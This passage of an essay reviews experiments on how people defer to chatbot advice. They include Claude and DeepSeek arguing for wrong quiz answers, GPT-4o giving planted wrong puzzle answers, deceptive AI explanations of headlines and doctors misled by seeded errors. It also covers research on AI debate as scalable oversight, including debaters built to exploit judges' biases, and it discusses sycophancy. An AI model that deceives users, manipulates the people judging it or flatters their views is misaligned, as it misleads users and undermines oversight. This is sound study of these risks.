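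Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment with DeepSeek v3 and replaced the forecasts with questions about finance and conspiracy theories. Accuracy was 75.3% for people who answered alone, 83.6% when DeepSeek argued for the right answer and 57.8% when it argued for the wrong one. This second experiment had no human persuaders, but compared with the human persuaders in the first, DeepSeek was clearly better only at misleading people.

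### Confidence, and what happened when people caught the model out

Claude wrote about 70 words per question and the human persuaders about 14. It also used more words that express complete certainty, such as "absolutely" and "definitely". When the researchers analyzed several message features together, only the density of these words still helped explain Claude's lead. They had not planned this analysis in advance or varied the wording at random. DeepSeek also used such words even more often than Claude but was less persuasive.

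If expressions of certainty did persuade people, those people were partly deferring to their partners. A word like "definitely" may suggest that the speaker knows the answer, but it adds no reason to the argument. The study's design can't separate the effect of certainty from the effect of the reasons, because partners could use both in every message.

On the first question, people followed Claude about 13 percentage points more often than they followed a human persuader. This lead shrank by about a point with each question, mainly because people became harder to mislead. Their willingness to accept Claude's right answers barely changed.

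The researchers also looked at people who had stayed at least 80% sure of the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one. Afterward, these people accepted 60.5% of Claude's answers, down from 72.6%. The equivalent share for human persuaders hardly changed. Claude's later arguments were presumably no worse than its earlier ones, so some of the earlier agreement probably rested on trust. People who had noticed Claude was wrong may also have started reading its arguments more critically.

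People could catch the chatbot's errors only on questions they already knew something about, and half of its advice was wrong. Users of a chatbot that is usually right have fewer chances to learn when to doubt it.

### Puzzles with an optional assistant

The quiz partners set out to persuade, whereas Shaw and Nave, in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026), studied what happens when people can ask a chatbot for the answer. They used seven puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. In a well-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

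In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could use GPT-4o as much or as little as they liked on every puzzle. Hidden instructions made the model give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, at random, with a short explanation each time.

People opened the chat on just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed the assistant's answer 92.7% of the time if it was right and 79.8% if it was wrong. People working alone got 45.8% of the puzzles right. Those with the assistant got 71.0% right when it had the right answer and 31.5% when it had the wrong one.

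The 79.8% probably overstates the assistant's influence. More than half of the answers from people working alone were wrong, and presumably many of them were the same tempting answer that the assistant gave, so some of the people who "followed" it had reached that answer themselves. The fall in accuracy gives a better estimate. It was 14.3 points across all puzzles, including those where people didn't open the chat. If the assistant had no effect on those, a wrong answer lowered accuracy by 14.3 / 0.528 = 27 points on the puzzles where people consulted it. By the same method, a right answer raised accuracy by 46 points.

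Access to the assistant also made people more confident. They rated their confidence at 77.0%, compared with 65.3% for people working alone. Their accuracy was only about 5 points higher on average, because half of the assistant's answers were wrong. People who received more wrong answers were not significantly less confident. In a later experiment that asked about confidence after each puzzle, people were about as confident when the assistant was wrong as when it was right.

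### What money and feedback changed

In their third experiment, Shaw and Nave paid some participants 20 cents and gave them an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and told them straight away whether they had been right. These people rejected 42.3% of the wrong answers they saw from the chatbot, compared with 20.0% of people without the rewards or feedback. They also accepted slightly more of the right answers, so they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones as well as more sceptical.

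The people given money and feedback were also better at the puzzles in general. On a single puzzle without the assistant, 64.2% of them were right, compared with 42.4% of the others. From that higher starting point, wrong advice still lowered their accuracy by about 19 points, compared with about 12 for the others. The difference could be due to chance, but it gives no sign that money and feedback protected people from bad advice beyond making them work harder. The experiment always combined the two, so it can't show whether people responded to the payment or to learning that the assistant made mistakes.

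In the second experiment, people did worse on the puzzles under a 30-second limit, with or without the assistant. Among those who used the assistant at least twice, accuracy on puzzles where it was wrong was 20.4% without the time limit and 12.1% with it.

Shaw and Nave call the pattern "cognitive surrender", meaning accepting an AI's answer without critical evaluation. Across all their experiments, when people consulted the assistant and it was wrong, they gave its answer 73.2% of the time. Shaw and Nave count all these cases as surrender. But the assistant always explained its answer, and someone who read the explanation carefully and found it convincing would have given the same answer as someone who copied it without reading the explanation. The experiments therefore can't separate deference from persuasion by a bad argument.

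Some of their other results suggest that people deferred to the AI. People who trusted AI more were more likely to follow its wrong answers, and in the first experiment people who scored higher on a short intelligence test were less likely to. The second result could also mean that people weighed the explanations and some were better at spotting the error.

### How accurate the model has to be

These figures give an estimate of when consulting a model is better than answering alone. Let *A* be people's accuracy alone, *R* their accuracy when the model argues for the right answer, and *W* their accuracy when it argues for the wrong one. If the model is right with probability *p*, people who consult it will be right with probability *pR* + (1 − *p*)*W*. This is more than *A* when *p* is greater than (*A* − *W*) / (*R* − *W*).

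In the quiz, talking to Claude would have helped people on average if Claude had been right on more than about 55% of the questions. This break-even point is (70.2 − 55.1) / (82.4 − 55.1) = 15.1 / 27.3. Sampling error alone gives it a plausible range of roughly 43% to 67%.

| Experiment | Accuracy alone | Model right | Model wrong | Break-even accuracy of the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiz with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 70.2% | 82.4% | 55.1% | 55% |
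| Quiz with DeepSeek v3 | 75.3% | 83.6% | 57.8% | 68% |
| Puzzles, first experiment | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% | 36% |
| Puzzles, third experiment, no rewards | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% | 31% |
| Puzzles, third experiment, rewards and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% | 53% |

The better people did alone, the more accurate the assistant had to be to help them. On the puzzles, even an assistant that was wrong half the time helped most people, because they did so badly without it. People with rewards and feedback needed a more accurate assistant because they had more right answers that bad advice could change.

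The calculation describes people who consulted the model and then used their own judgment. Someone who copied every answer would be right as often as the model, so in the quiz with Claude they would break even if Claude were right 70% of the time. Using judgment lowered that threshold because people rejected some of the wrong answers. They also rejected some of the right ones, so even a perfect Claude would have brought them only to 82.4%. The two strategies do equally well when *p*, Claude's accuracy, satisfies *p* = 0.551 + 0.273*p*, which gives about 76%. Quiz takers did better by judging Claude's answers for themselves when its accuracy was below that level, but would have done better to copy them when it was above.

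So people who defer to a very reliable model can get more right answers than people who weigh its arguments, but it is hard to know how reliable the model is on a given question. Current models would probably exceed every threshold in the table on ordinary trivia, but people also ask them about subjects on which nobody has measured their accuracy.

Ordinary mistakes may also differ from the ones in these experiments, where chance decided which questions the model got wrong. A model in ordinary use probably makes more mistakes on hard questions. Those mistakes would do less damage where people would have been wrong anyway, but they would also be harder to notice.

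### A verdict with and without reasons

A direct way to look for deference is to have the AI give its verdict without reasons. *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) did this with 1,192 Americans, who rated 20 news headlines or trivia statements from 1 ("Definitely False") to 5 ("Definitely True"). After each rating, an AI told them whether the statement was true, and they could change their answer. About half of the verdicts were wrong. Some participants saw only the verdict, and others also saw an explanation written by GPT-3, an early OpenAI model.

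One of the headlines, which the researchers classed as true, was about rats besieging a New York restaurant, eating avocados and attacking staff. The deceptive explanation was that the headline was false because the story came from a British tabloid, cited unnamed managers and had not appeared in any reliable outlet, which would be good reasons to doubt it if they were true.

Wrong verdicts left belief in false headlines 0.71 points higher than correct verdicts did when neither came with an explanation, and 1.03 points higher when both did. For true headlines, a wrong verdict lowered belief by 1.01 points without an explanation and 1.41 points with one. In both cases, the verdict alone produced about 70% of the effect of a verdict with an explanation. On trivia, explanations made no clear difference to the effect of a wrong verdict.

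A bare "This is FALSE" contains no argument, so people who changed their rating after seeing it were relying on the AI's word, or at least treating its verdict as evidence. Their change in rating is the clearest measure of deference among the experiments with known answers. The remaining 30% is harder to interpret, because a detailed explanation can both give people reasons and make the AI seem better informed.

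Readers paid some attention to content. Deceptive explanations that did not logically support the verdict raised belief in false headlines by 0.35 points less than those that did. But people who considered themselves knowledgeable about a false headline were slightly more likely to believe it after a deceptive explanation, and people who did better on a test of careful thinking were not clearly better protected. Careful thinking may help more with a puzzle, which people can work out themselves, than with a news report, which they would have to look up.

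Danry and colleagues also conclude that deceptive explanations were more persuasive than honest ones, because people changed their ratings more after reading the deceptive ones. They did not preregister this comparison. Honest feedback may also have agreed more often with what people already thought, giving them less reason to change their ratings.

### Moral advice without an argument

Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, tested the same distinction on questions with no answer key. In one dilemma, a person has promised to sell an old laptop to an uncle for $200 and then finds an online buyer who will pay $300. British participants said what the person should do, asked a chatbot for advice on other problems, and then saw its advice on this one.

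In the main experiment on reasons, with 663 people, the advice always favoured the selfish choice. The researchers varied how the chatbot defended it:

- Some people read plausible reasons, such as what the extra $100 could pay for.
- Others read a recommendation followed by a neutral restatement of the dilemma, to keep the length similar.
- The rest read absurd reasons, such as that a laptop might become sentient and feel underappreciated at the lower price.

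The recommendation without reasons moved people about 7 points towards the selfish choice on a 100-point scale. Plausible reasons did not work significantly better. Absurd reasons moved people about 7 points the other way, which the researchers had not predicted.

Landes and colleagues conclude that people defer to advice that seems good enough, unless something is obviously wrong with it. The evidence for deference is fairly good, but the study doesn't show that reasons add nothing. If the two groups were about equal in size, the published averages imply a shift of about 10 points with plausible reasons and 7 without. The researchers planned the study to detect a difference of about a quarter of a standard deviation in people's final answers, or 8 to 9 points, so it could easily have missed a difference of 3.

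The advice without reasons was also not entirely free of them, since it repeated that the laptop could fetch $300, the main argument for breaking the promise. A recommendation can also make people think of their own reasons, in which case they would be persuaded by an argument the chatbot never made.

In *Justification optional* (2026), an experiment with 1,269 people, Krügel and colleagues similarly found that participants accepted moral advice no more readily when it came with reasons. The same was true when they thought it came from a human moral adviser, so this deference may not be specific to machines.

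People's opinion of the chatbot mattered less than might be expected. In an earlier experiment by Landes and colleagues, some of the 490 participants first used a version that gave ridiculous advice. It told someone whose teammates were not doing their share to hold daily interpretive dance sessions. These participants trusted the chatbot less, yet its later, sensible-looking advice on the dilemma influenced them about as much as it did the other participants. By contrast, the quiz takers who caught Claude arguing for a wrong answer did become harder to persuade. Perhaps they suspected deliberate deception and read its later arguments with that in mind, whereas someone who has seen silly advice can still recognise sensible advice.

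### Doctors given faulty advice

Experiments with doctors show that wrong suggestions can mislead even experts. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

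When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The suggestion was a rating category rather than an argument, so this looks much more like deference than persuasion.

A language model can also give doctors reasons for its suggestions. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in Pakistan between June and August 2025. According to NEJM Clinician's summary, 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six fictitious cases and could consult GPT-4o. The researchers gave one group error-free suggestions and inserted clinically significant errors into the other group's. About 70% of the doctors consulted the model, and those exposed to the flawed suggestions did significantly worse.

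The doctors had learned about AI and were free to ignore its advice, but this wasn't enough to protect them. The trial had no group of doctors working without access to AI advice, so nobody can calculate how accurate the model would have needed to be to help them, or how much of the gap came from good advice raising one group's scores. The trial also didn't compare advice that gave reasons with advice that didn't.

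*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports the same team's later test of a remedy, using a newer model, ChatGPT-5.1. In the trial, 72 doctors with AI training each assessed six cases, and three of the model's recommendations contained deliberate errors. Some doctors also saw how accurate ChatGPT had been on standard tests, and an accuracy score and a traffic-light signal for each recommendation. The score was the average of ratings from three other language models.

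Doctors who saw these warnings scored significantly higher on diagnostic reasoning. They may have checked the recommendations marked as doubtful more carefully and found the errors themselves. They may also have deferred to the traffic light instead of to ChatGPT. Deferring to the traffic light would work well except when all the models made the same mistake.

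## Hearing two chatbots argue opposite sides

Most of the chatbots in these experiments argued for one answer unopposed. An obvious remedy is to have a second model argue for the other answer and let the person compare their arguments. AI safety researchers have studied this arrangement since 2018, though for a different purpose. If models become able to answer questions that the people checking their work can't, a debate between two models might help those people tell a right answer from one that only sounds right.

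### How the debates work

Researchers choose a question with two answers, one right and one wrong. Two equally capable debaters each defend one answer, usually over several rounds, in front of a judge who knows less about the question than they do. The judge then picks an answer. Researchers compare the judge's accuracy with that of judges who heard only one adviser, or none. The single adviser argues for the right answer half the time, and the judge can question the adviser.

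Debate might favour the truth because refuting a lie may be easier than telling a convincing one. Suppose someone claims that a character in a story stayed at home all night, but a passage in the story contradicts this. A lone adviser can avoid mentioning the passage, but an opponent will want to quote it. Even a claim the judge can't check becomes more credible if a capable opponent has tried to refute it and failed. Debate only works this way if the opponent is good enough to find the flaw and the judge can recognise it.

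### Early results with a hidden story

For *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) recruited 19 people, most of them from New York University's debate team, to debate and judge questions about science fiction stories. The debaters had the full story, while the judges saw only the arguments and short quotations, which the software marked as genuine. In some sessions, OpenAI's GPT-4 replaced the human debaters.

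*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used the same kind of question with a stronger AI debater. GPT-4 Turbo drafted 16 versions of each argument, and the software kept the version it rated most persuasive.

| Who argued | Judges with no help | One adviser | Two debaters |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (Michael and colleagues) | not tested | 74% | 84% |
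| GPT-4 (Michael and colleagues) | not tested | 80% | 78% |
| GPT-4 Turbo (Khan and colleagues) | 60% | 78% | 88% |

Debate probably didn't help judges with GPT-4 because the model was bad at defending wrong answers. When it was the only adviser and defended a wrong answer, judges were still right 87% of the time, so an opponent could correct few mistakes. Human advisers who defended a wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time. Current models argue much better than GPT-4 did, so the human results may now be a better guide to how debate would work with them.

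Khan and colleagues also varied how persuasive the models were, this time with language models as judges. More persuasive debaters made the judges more accurate, while more persuasive lone advisers made them less accurate. But the researchers limit their findings to debates in which the judge sees verified evidence. Without that evidence, the debater on the wrong side could invent a different story, and a judge who had never read the original couldn't tell.

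The benefit shrank when there was no hidden text. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested nine sets of questions, including mathematics, logic and science, with weaker language models in place of human judges. Debate beat a single adviser throughout. But when the judges had the same information as the debaters, they did little or no better with a debate than on their own. When there was a hidden article, letting the judges read it worked better than any debate. So debate seems to help most when the debaters have information that the judge can't get directly.

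A single adviser is also a weak comparison, because it argues for the wrong answer half of the time. In the earlier quiz, people who heard Claude argue for right and wrong answers equally often averaged about 69% correct, slightly below the 70% average for people who answered alone.

### Judges who already had a view

The judges of the science fiction debates had no opinion about the answers beforehand. For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) chose a subject on which people already had opinions, COVID-19. They recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views and half with sceptical ones, to judge specific claims, such as whether homemade cloth masks work less well than surgical ones. Two copies of GPT-4o debated, citing sources, and the judge could question both.

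Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after a debate and went from 61.4% to 60.0% after a conversation with one adviser. Much of the advantage came from people keeping right answers. Those with mainstream views switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 8.6% of debates, compared with 22.9% of conversations with an adviser. Debate's lead over the single adviser was 15.2 points in this group. Its 4.7-point lead among the sceptics could be due to chance, so the evidence is weakest for the people whose general views were furthest from the scientific consensus.

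The published breakdown can also be used to estimate how often a single adviser would have to be right to match the debate. People ended up right in about 84% of sessions when the adviser was right and 37% when it was wrong. With an adviser that was right 70% of the time, they would therefore have been right in about 70% of sessions (0.70 × 84 + 0.30 × 37), the same as with the debate. On many factual questions, a current chatbot with no assigned side is probably right more often than that. As with the quiz, the estimate is rough because a real adviser's mistakes wouldn't be random.

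In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) used a newer model and gave the debaters no hidden text. Across five experiments, 507 people answered questions about little-known developments in science and technology, and about half began with a false belief about the topic. Each person in the main debate experiment read one debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, while the accuracy of people who questioned one adviser went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

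The debate group started well below the 50% that guessing would give, so some of its 16-point gain could have come from guessing again. Two other groups also read debates before discussing them, one with other people and one with AI models. Reading the debate raised their accuracy by 11 and 4 points respectively, and either increase could be due to chance. The average gain across the three groups is about 10 points, which still suggests that debate can help people without a hidden text, but by less than the 16-point gain implies.

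People's confidence after the debate partly indicated whether they were right. Those who were at least 85% sure were right 75% of the time, though only about 28% of judgments were that confident. Combining several people's answers worked better still. When Carro and colleagues weighted group votes by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Discussing the debate as a group brought no further improvement.

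A person at home might ask another chatbot to decide who won, but AI judges had mixed results. After reading the debates, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though the drop may be due to chance.

### When the judge can't tell who is right

A judge can fail to recognise a flaw even when an opponent points it out. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people read debates between two models about who was guilty in a detective puzzle. In most of the debates, one side presented its case in a style designed to exploit common biases. This style moved verdicts 8.6 points towards that side, whether or not it was accusing the right person.

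The manipulative side's opponent had less chance of winning these debates than a live opponent would. The researchers rewrote the manipulative side's arguments but not the other side's replies, so the opponent was answering an earlier, plainer version. A live opponent might have called out the manipulation. Judges who identified the manipulative side were less likely to choose it (48%, compared with 63% of the other judges), but only 30% of judges identified it.

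Judges were also right 63% of the time when the side with the true answer spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Speaking order may matter, but there were only four puzzles and each always used the same order, so the two in which the true side spoke first may just have been easier.

Two equally skilled debaters can leave a judge with two plausible stories and no way to choose between them. In medicine, for example, one may cite a trial and the other may say it had a serious flaw, and a judge who can't read the trial has to guess. A bigger gap in ability between model and judge probably makes this worse. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites an earlier comparison of four kinds of oversight game. Debate had the highest success rate in that comparison, but every method did worse as the supervised system grew stronger.

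*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) proposes having the two models cooperate instead, reducing a complicated disagreement to simpler points that a weaker judge can verify. In the medical example, they might agree that the answer depends on how many patients dropped out of the trial, which the judge could look up.

Debate has a different problem with questions of value, which have no correct answer. A debater can expose a false estimate of what a basic income would cost, but can't refute someone's preference for security over lower taxes. Opinion ratings also may not show whether the debate helped, because two equally persuasive advocates could leave a person's rating unchanged even though the person now understands both positions much better. Michael and colleagues note that debate might work differently on political and ethical issues, which they did not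 test.

### Asking one chatbot to disagree or ask questions

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is like a judge with a single adviser. The simplest change is to ask the chatbot to argue against the person's view or question their reasons for it.

In *Can AI Make a "Thinking Partner" for Young Adults*, a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, Ekşi (2026) compared these two styles with a chatbot that gave balanced information. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, played both the chatbots and the 159 imaginary young adults who talked with them, so no people took part. The results cover 155 of these simulated young adults, who rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that individual lifestyle changes are a meaningful and necessary part of addressing climate change.

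| Chatbot's style | Average change in agreement |
|---|---|
| Argued against the person's view | −0.42 |
| Questioned the person's reasons | +1.06 |
| Gave balanced information | +1.37 |

Ekşi suggests that the arguing chatbot may have provoked resistance. But it argued against whatever position each simulated person took, and most of them seem to have agreed with the statement at the start. If so, the fall in agreement means the chatbot persuaded some of them. Oddly, balanced information produced the largest change. The model may have tended to become more agreeable as a conversation went on. Ekşi says the results don't generalise to people, and the thesis is best read as a trial run for an experiment with human participants.

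In *It Matters How You Say It*, Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues (2026) tested how people respond to questions and other styles of advice. The 98 participants judged whether claims were true and could ask for advice that the researchers had written in one of eight styles. Accuracy rose most after a direct statement of the correct information and after a step-by-step explanation, not after questions. The explanation also encouraged deeper reflection. People most liked a third style, which offered related but tangential context. Each style came with its own five claims, so the claims, rather than the styles, could explain the differences.

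The tone of a counterargument may also affect how people respond to it. *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (Song et al., 2026) describes work by Tanprasert and colleagues in which a persuasive debating chatbot encouraged people to reflect on their own views, while a combative one led them to reinforce their counterarguments. A user who wants to test an opinion is therefore probably better off asking for a strong case than a hostile one.

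### One model writing both cases

A user can also ask one chatbot for the best case on each side. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) tested something close to this with 192 people and questions requiring specialist knowledge. GPT-4 answered 75% of the questions correctly, and participants knew it was usually but not always right. Half of the participants first read GPT-4's arguments for both answers. Everyone could then talk with it freely.

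Reading both cases gave no overall advantage, but it made people more accurate on the questions the model got wrong. Those were only a quarter of the questions, so a 3-point loss on the rest, for example, would cancel a 9-point gain on them. Kenton and colleagues saw this kind of trade-off when they let the model choose which answer to defend. Compared with hearing the model alone, debate made judges much better at rejecting its wrong answers and slightly worse at accepting its right ones. Asking for both sides may therefore be most useful when there is reason to doubt the chatbot's first answer.

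When one model writes a separate essay for each side, it doesn't have to address the opposing arguments. The essay for a basic income might cite an encouraging trial and the essay against it a discouraging one, without telling the reader whether either trial was well run. When two models reply to each other, each can criticize the trial the other cites. Rahman's and Carro's teams each used two copies of one model for this. But copies have the same gaps in knowledge, so neither is likely to correct a mistake that both would make. Chatbots from different companies might catch more of each other's errors.

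A user can paste each case into a new conversation with the same chatbot and ask for a rebuttal. Karpathy's story does not include this step.

The evidence that replies help is mixed. When Kenton and colleagues cut their debates from three rounds to one, so that neither side could respond, their AI judges did about as well. In the human debates run by Michael and colleagues, a quarter of the wrong verdicts came from judges who had stopped after the opening statements. This suggests that waiting for the replies would have helped them, but Michael and colleagues do not report how often judges who stopped that early were right.

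## How much a convincing argument from a chatbot should count

Someone who asks a chatbot to argue against their view and finds the argument convincing still has to decide how much less confident to be. One answer is that their confidence shouldn't change at all.

### The case for ignoring a good argument

Scott Alexander's *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (2013) begins with a friend in business who complained that job applicants lacked the basic skill of believing arguments. The friend thought that people who hear a valid argument should accept its conclusion, even if they dislike it. Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, thinks people often have good reason not to. He used to read fringe books about ancient history and find them obviously correct, then read the rebuttals and find those obviously correct too. He now expects to judge such arguments badly, so he doesn't try. Alexander writes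 that if someone insists on explaining a new theory of the Early Bronze Age to him, he will say that it makes complete sense and still refuse to change his mind.

His reasoning has four steps:

1. A skilled arguer can make a false claim as convincing as a true one.
2. The listener can't tell from the argument which kind of claim it is.
3. The listener would therefore end up convinced equally often whether the claim was true or false.
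4. So being convinced is no evidence for the claim, and the listener should keep their earlier opinion.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true. An observation supports a claim only if it is more likely when the claim is true than when the claim is false.

Alexander applies this mainly to notoriously deceptive arguments in fields he knows little about. In ancient history, keeping his earlier opinion also means agreeing with nearly all professional historians. Someone wondering whether to change jobs has no such consensus, so refusing to listen would only keep them at whatever they happened to think first.

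### How the speaker chose the facts

*What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* (2007), by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about rationality and AI, proposes a less drastic answer. Yudkowsky imagines a clever arguer trying to sell a box that may contain a diamond. The arguer may say only true things but can leave things out. If the box has a blue stamp, and such stamps are more common on boxes with diamonds, the arguer will mention the stamp and omit every sign that the box is empty. A listener who takes each fact at face value could end up believing anything.

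Yudkowsky illustrates the problem with a coin that lands heads either two thirds or one third of the time, both equally likely at first. Someone flips it ten times and reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips came up heads. The chance that the coin favours heads could then be almost anything, depending on how the speaker chose which flips to report. Three possible rules give very different results:

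| How the speaker chose what to report | Chance that the coin favours heads |
|---|---|
| Picked those three flips before seeing any results | 89% |
| Names three heads whenever there are at least three | 59% |
| Names every head and no tails | 6% |

Under the first rule, each head is twice as likely if the coin favours heads, so three heads make the odds 8 to 1 that it does. Under the last rule, a report of three heads means the other seven flips were tails, which makes the odds 16 to 1 in favour of tails. The middle rule is closest to a chatbot with an assigned side. Ten flips include at least three heads 99.7% of the time if the coin favours heads, but also 70% of the time if it favours tails, so hearing about three heads is only weak evidence.

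Yudkowsky also warns against dismissing every unwelcome argument as one-sided. People who know a dispute well have usually heard the best points for their own side, so they have no reason to think the arguer is hiding more of them, and a new fact against that side should count. Someone hearing about a subject for the first time, from one side only, should be much more careful. By this standard, Karpathy was well placed to judge the rebuttal of his blog post, since he had just spent four hours on the arguments it left out.

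In the comments on Yudkowsky's essay, a reader who signs as "g" suggests comparing a one-sided case with the one a capable arguer could make from evenly balanced evidence. If the two are equally good, a listener who started at 50% should stay there. A better case should raise their confidence, and a worse one should lower it. A current chatbot can write a fluent case with many points on almost any subject, so fluency and length alone should hardly change anyone's confidence.

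Yudkowsky replies to another commenter that confidence should rise with each point and then drop when the arguer stops, because the listener learns that there are no more points. A chatbot usually stops because its reply has reached a normal length, so the user learns less from it. The user can recover some of this information by asking for more arguments and seeing how soon they become weak. But the chatbot may make some of them up, which Yudkowsky's arguer isn't allowed to do.

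### Whether listeners can tell strong arguments from weak ones

The experiments only partly support Alexander's premises. Chatbots that could invent evidence argued for conspiracy theories about as effectively as against them, but they were much less effective at arguing for them when they had to be accurate. A false claim can therefore be as convincing as a true one, though it isn't always.

In *How Gullible Are We?* (2017), a review of research in psychology and social science, the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argues that people check what they hear against what they already believe and consider whether the speaker is competent and honest. They also respond more to strong arguments than to weak ones, at least when they care about the subject. He points out that propaganda and campaign advertising often fail.

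Some of the chatbot experiments fit this view. In the study by Landes and colleagues, absurd reasons for breaking a promise pushed people the other way. Danry and colleagues found that explanations raised belief in false headlines less when they didn't logically support the verdict. But when chatbots debated politics, listeners' suspicions of lying were almost unrelated to how many of the claims were false.

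These results are compatible if people are fairly good at noticing that a reason doesn't support a conclusion, but bad at noticing that the reason is untrue. Anyone can reject the idea that a laptop might feel underappreciated, but an invented employment figure from a foreign trial of basic income is hard for most people to reject, because they have nothing to compare it with. Chatbots seldom give absurd reasons unless asked to, so the skill Mercier describes probably protects people less on unfamiliar factual questions than on arguments where they can follow every step of the reasoning themselves.

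Mercier's evidence raises another worry about Alexander's advice. If people already resist most attempts to persuade them, they probably reject some true claims, and a rule of ignoring convincing arguments would lead them to reject more.

### How far confidence should fall

Suppose someone is 70% sure of a conclusion, asks a model to argue the opposite, and finds its case convincing. How much their confidence should fall depends on how often the model would convince them if they were wrong and how often it would if they were right.

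Suppose a person is 70% confident in a conclusion, and a chatbot would convince them to doubt it 90% of the time if they are wrong and 80% of the time if they are right. Out of 100 such conclusions, 70 would be right and 30 wrong. The chatbot would convince them to doubt 56 of the right ones and 27 of the wrong ones. They would therefore have been right in 56 of the 83 cases where it convinced them, so their confidence should fall only to about 67%.

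If the model could talk them out of a conclusion only 30% of the time when they are right, it would talk them out of 21 right conclusions and the same 27 wrong ones. They would have been right in 21 of those 48 cases, so their confidence should fall to about 44%. In general, if *p* is the initial confidence, *r* the chance of being talked out of a right conclusion and *w* the chance of being talked out of a wrong one, the new confidence is *pr* / (*pr* + (1 − *p*)*w*).

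The number that matters is the likelihood ratio, *w*/*r*. It is the probability that the person ends up convinced if they are wrong, divided by the probability that they end up convinced if they are right. The ratio is about 1.1 in the first example and 3 in the second. Alexander's argument depends on the ratio being exactly 1.

An argument that fails to convince is also evidence. In the first example, the model fails to convince the person in 17 cases out of 100, and the person is right in 14 of those, so their confidence should rise to 82% after a failed argument. In the second, it should rise to 94%. In both examples, the person's average confidence across successful and failed arguments stays at 70%. Someone who can predict that a chatbot's rebuttal will make them less sure should therefore be less sure before reading it.

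With the same numbers and a ratio of 1.1, people who accept every argument that convinces them, as Alexander's friend wanted, correct 27 mistakes but give up 56 right answers. They end up right 41% of the time instead of 70%. With a ratio of 3, they still correct 27 mistakes but give up only 21 right answers, and end up right 76% of the time.

In the quiz by Liu and colleagues, Claude on balance corrected about 41% of wrong answers and overturned about 22% of right ones, a ratio of roughly 1.9. At that ratio, someone 70% sure of an answer should drop to about 55% when Claude convincingly argues against it. But if most of the changed answers were guesses, the ratio for people who were 70% sure may have been 1 or lower.

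Few people know their own numbers, but they could estimate them by collecting questions that have two possible answers and tossing a coin to decide which answer the chatbot defends. For each question, they would record whether the chatbot convinced them before looking up the correct answer. Thirty questions would be enough to tell an *r* of 80% from one of 30%, but not from one of 70%.

### What an unassigned answer adds

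When a user tells a chatbot which side to argue, the side it argues is no evidence about the truth, because the user chose it. But if a chatbot that is usually right reaches its own answer and disagrees with the user, that disagreement is some evidence that the user is wrong, even if the chatbot gives poor reasons or none.

Suppose a person holds 100 conclusions with 70% confidence and is right about 70 of them, and a model is right 80% of the time on the same questions. The model will wrongly contradict 14 of the 70 correct conclusions and correctly contradict 24 of the 30 wrong ones. The person is therefore right in 14 of the 38 cases where the model disagrees. When it disagrees, their confidence should fall from 70% to about 37%. This assumes that the model's mistakes are equally common on questions the person gets right and questions they get wrong.

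The fall is larger than in either example with an assigned side, and a one-word answer would be enough to justify it. A very persuasive rebuttal written on request can be much weaker evidence than a simple "no" from a reliable model that didn't know what the user hoped to hear.

Sycophancy weakens this evidence. Once a user reveals their view, for example, a model might repeat it in some of its answers and judge the question with 80% accuracy in the rest.

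| Share of answers that repeat the user's view | Model agrees when the user is right | Model agrees when the user is wrong | Likelihood ratio of agreement | User's confidence after agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | 20% | 4 | 90% |
| 50% | 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 78% |
| 90% | 98% | 92% | 1.07 | 71% |

The user starts at 70% in each row. As the model becomes more sycophantic, the ratio for agreement approaches 1, at which point agreement is no evidence at all. The blog post *I Trust LLMs More When They Tell Me I’m Wrong* makes the same point: "Agreement is informative only when disagreement is a credible outcome." Disagreement keeps its full ratio of 4 in this simple case, because a model that is only repeating the user never disagrees.

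A chatbot's concession under pressure is also weak evidence that it was wrong. In Kim and Khashabi's experiments, a correction with no reasons made models drop 93% of their wrong answers and 76% of their right ones, a ratio of about 1.2. Someone who was 70% sure that a model was wrong should have become only 74% sure after seeing it give in to such a correction.

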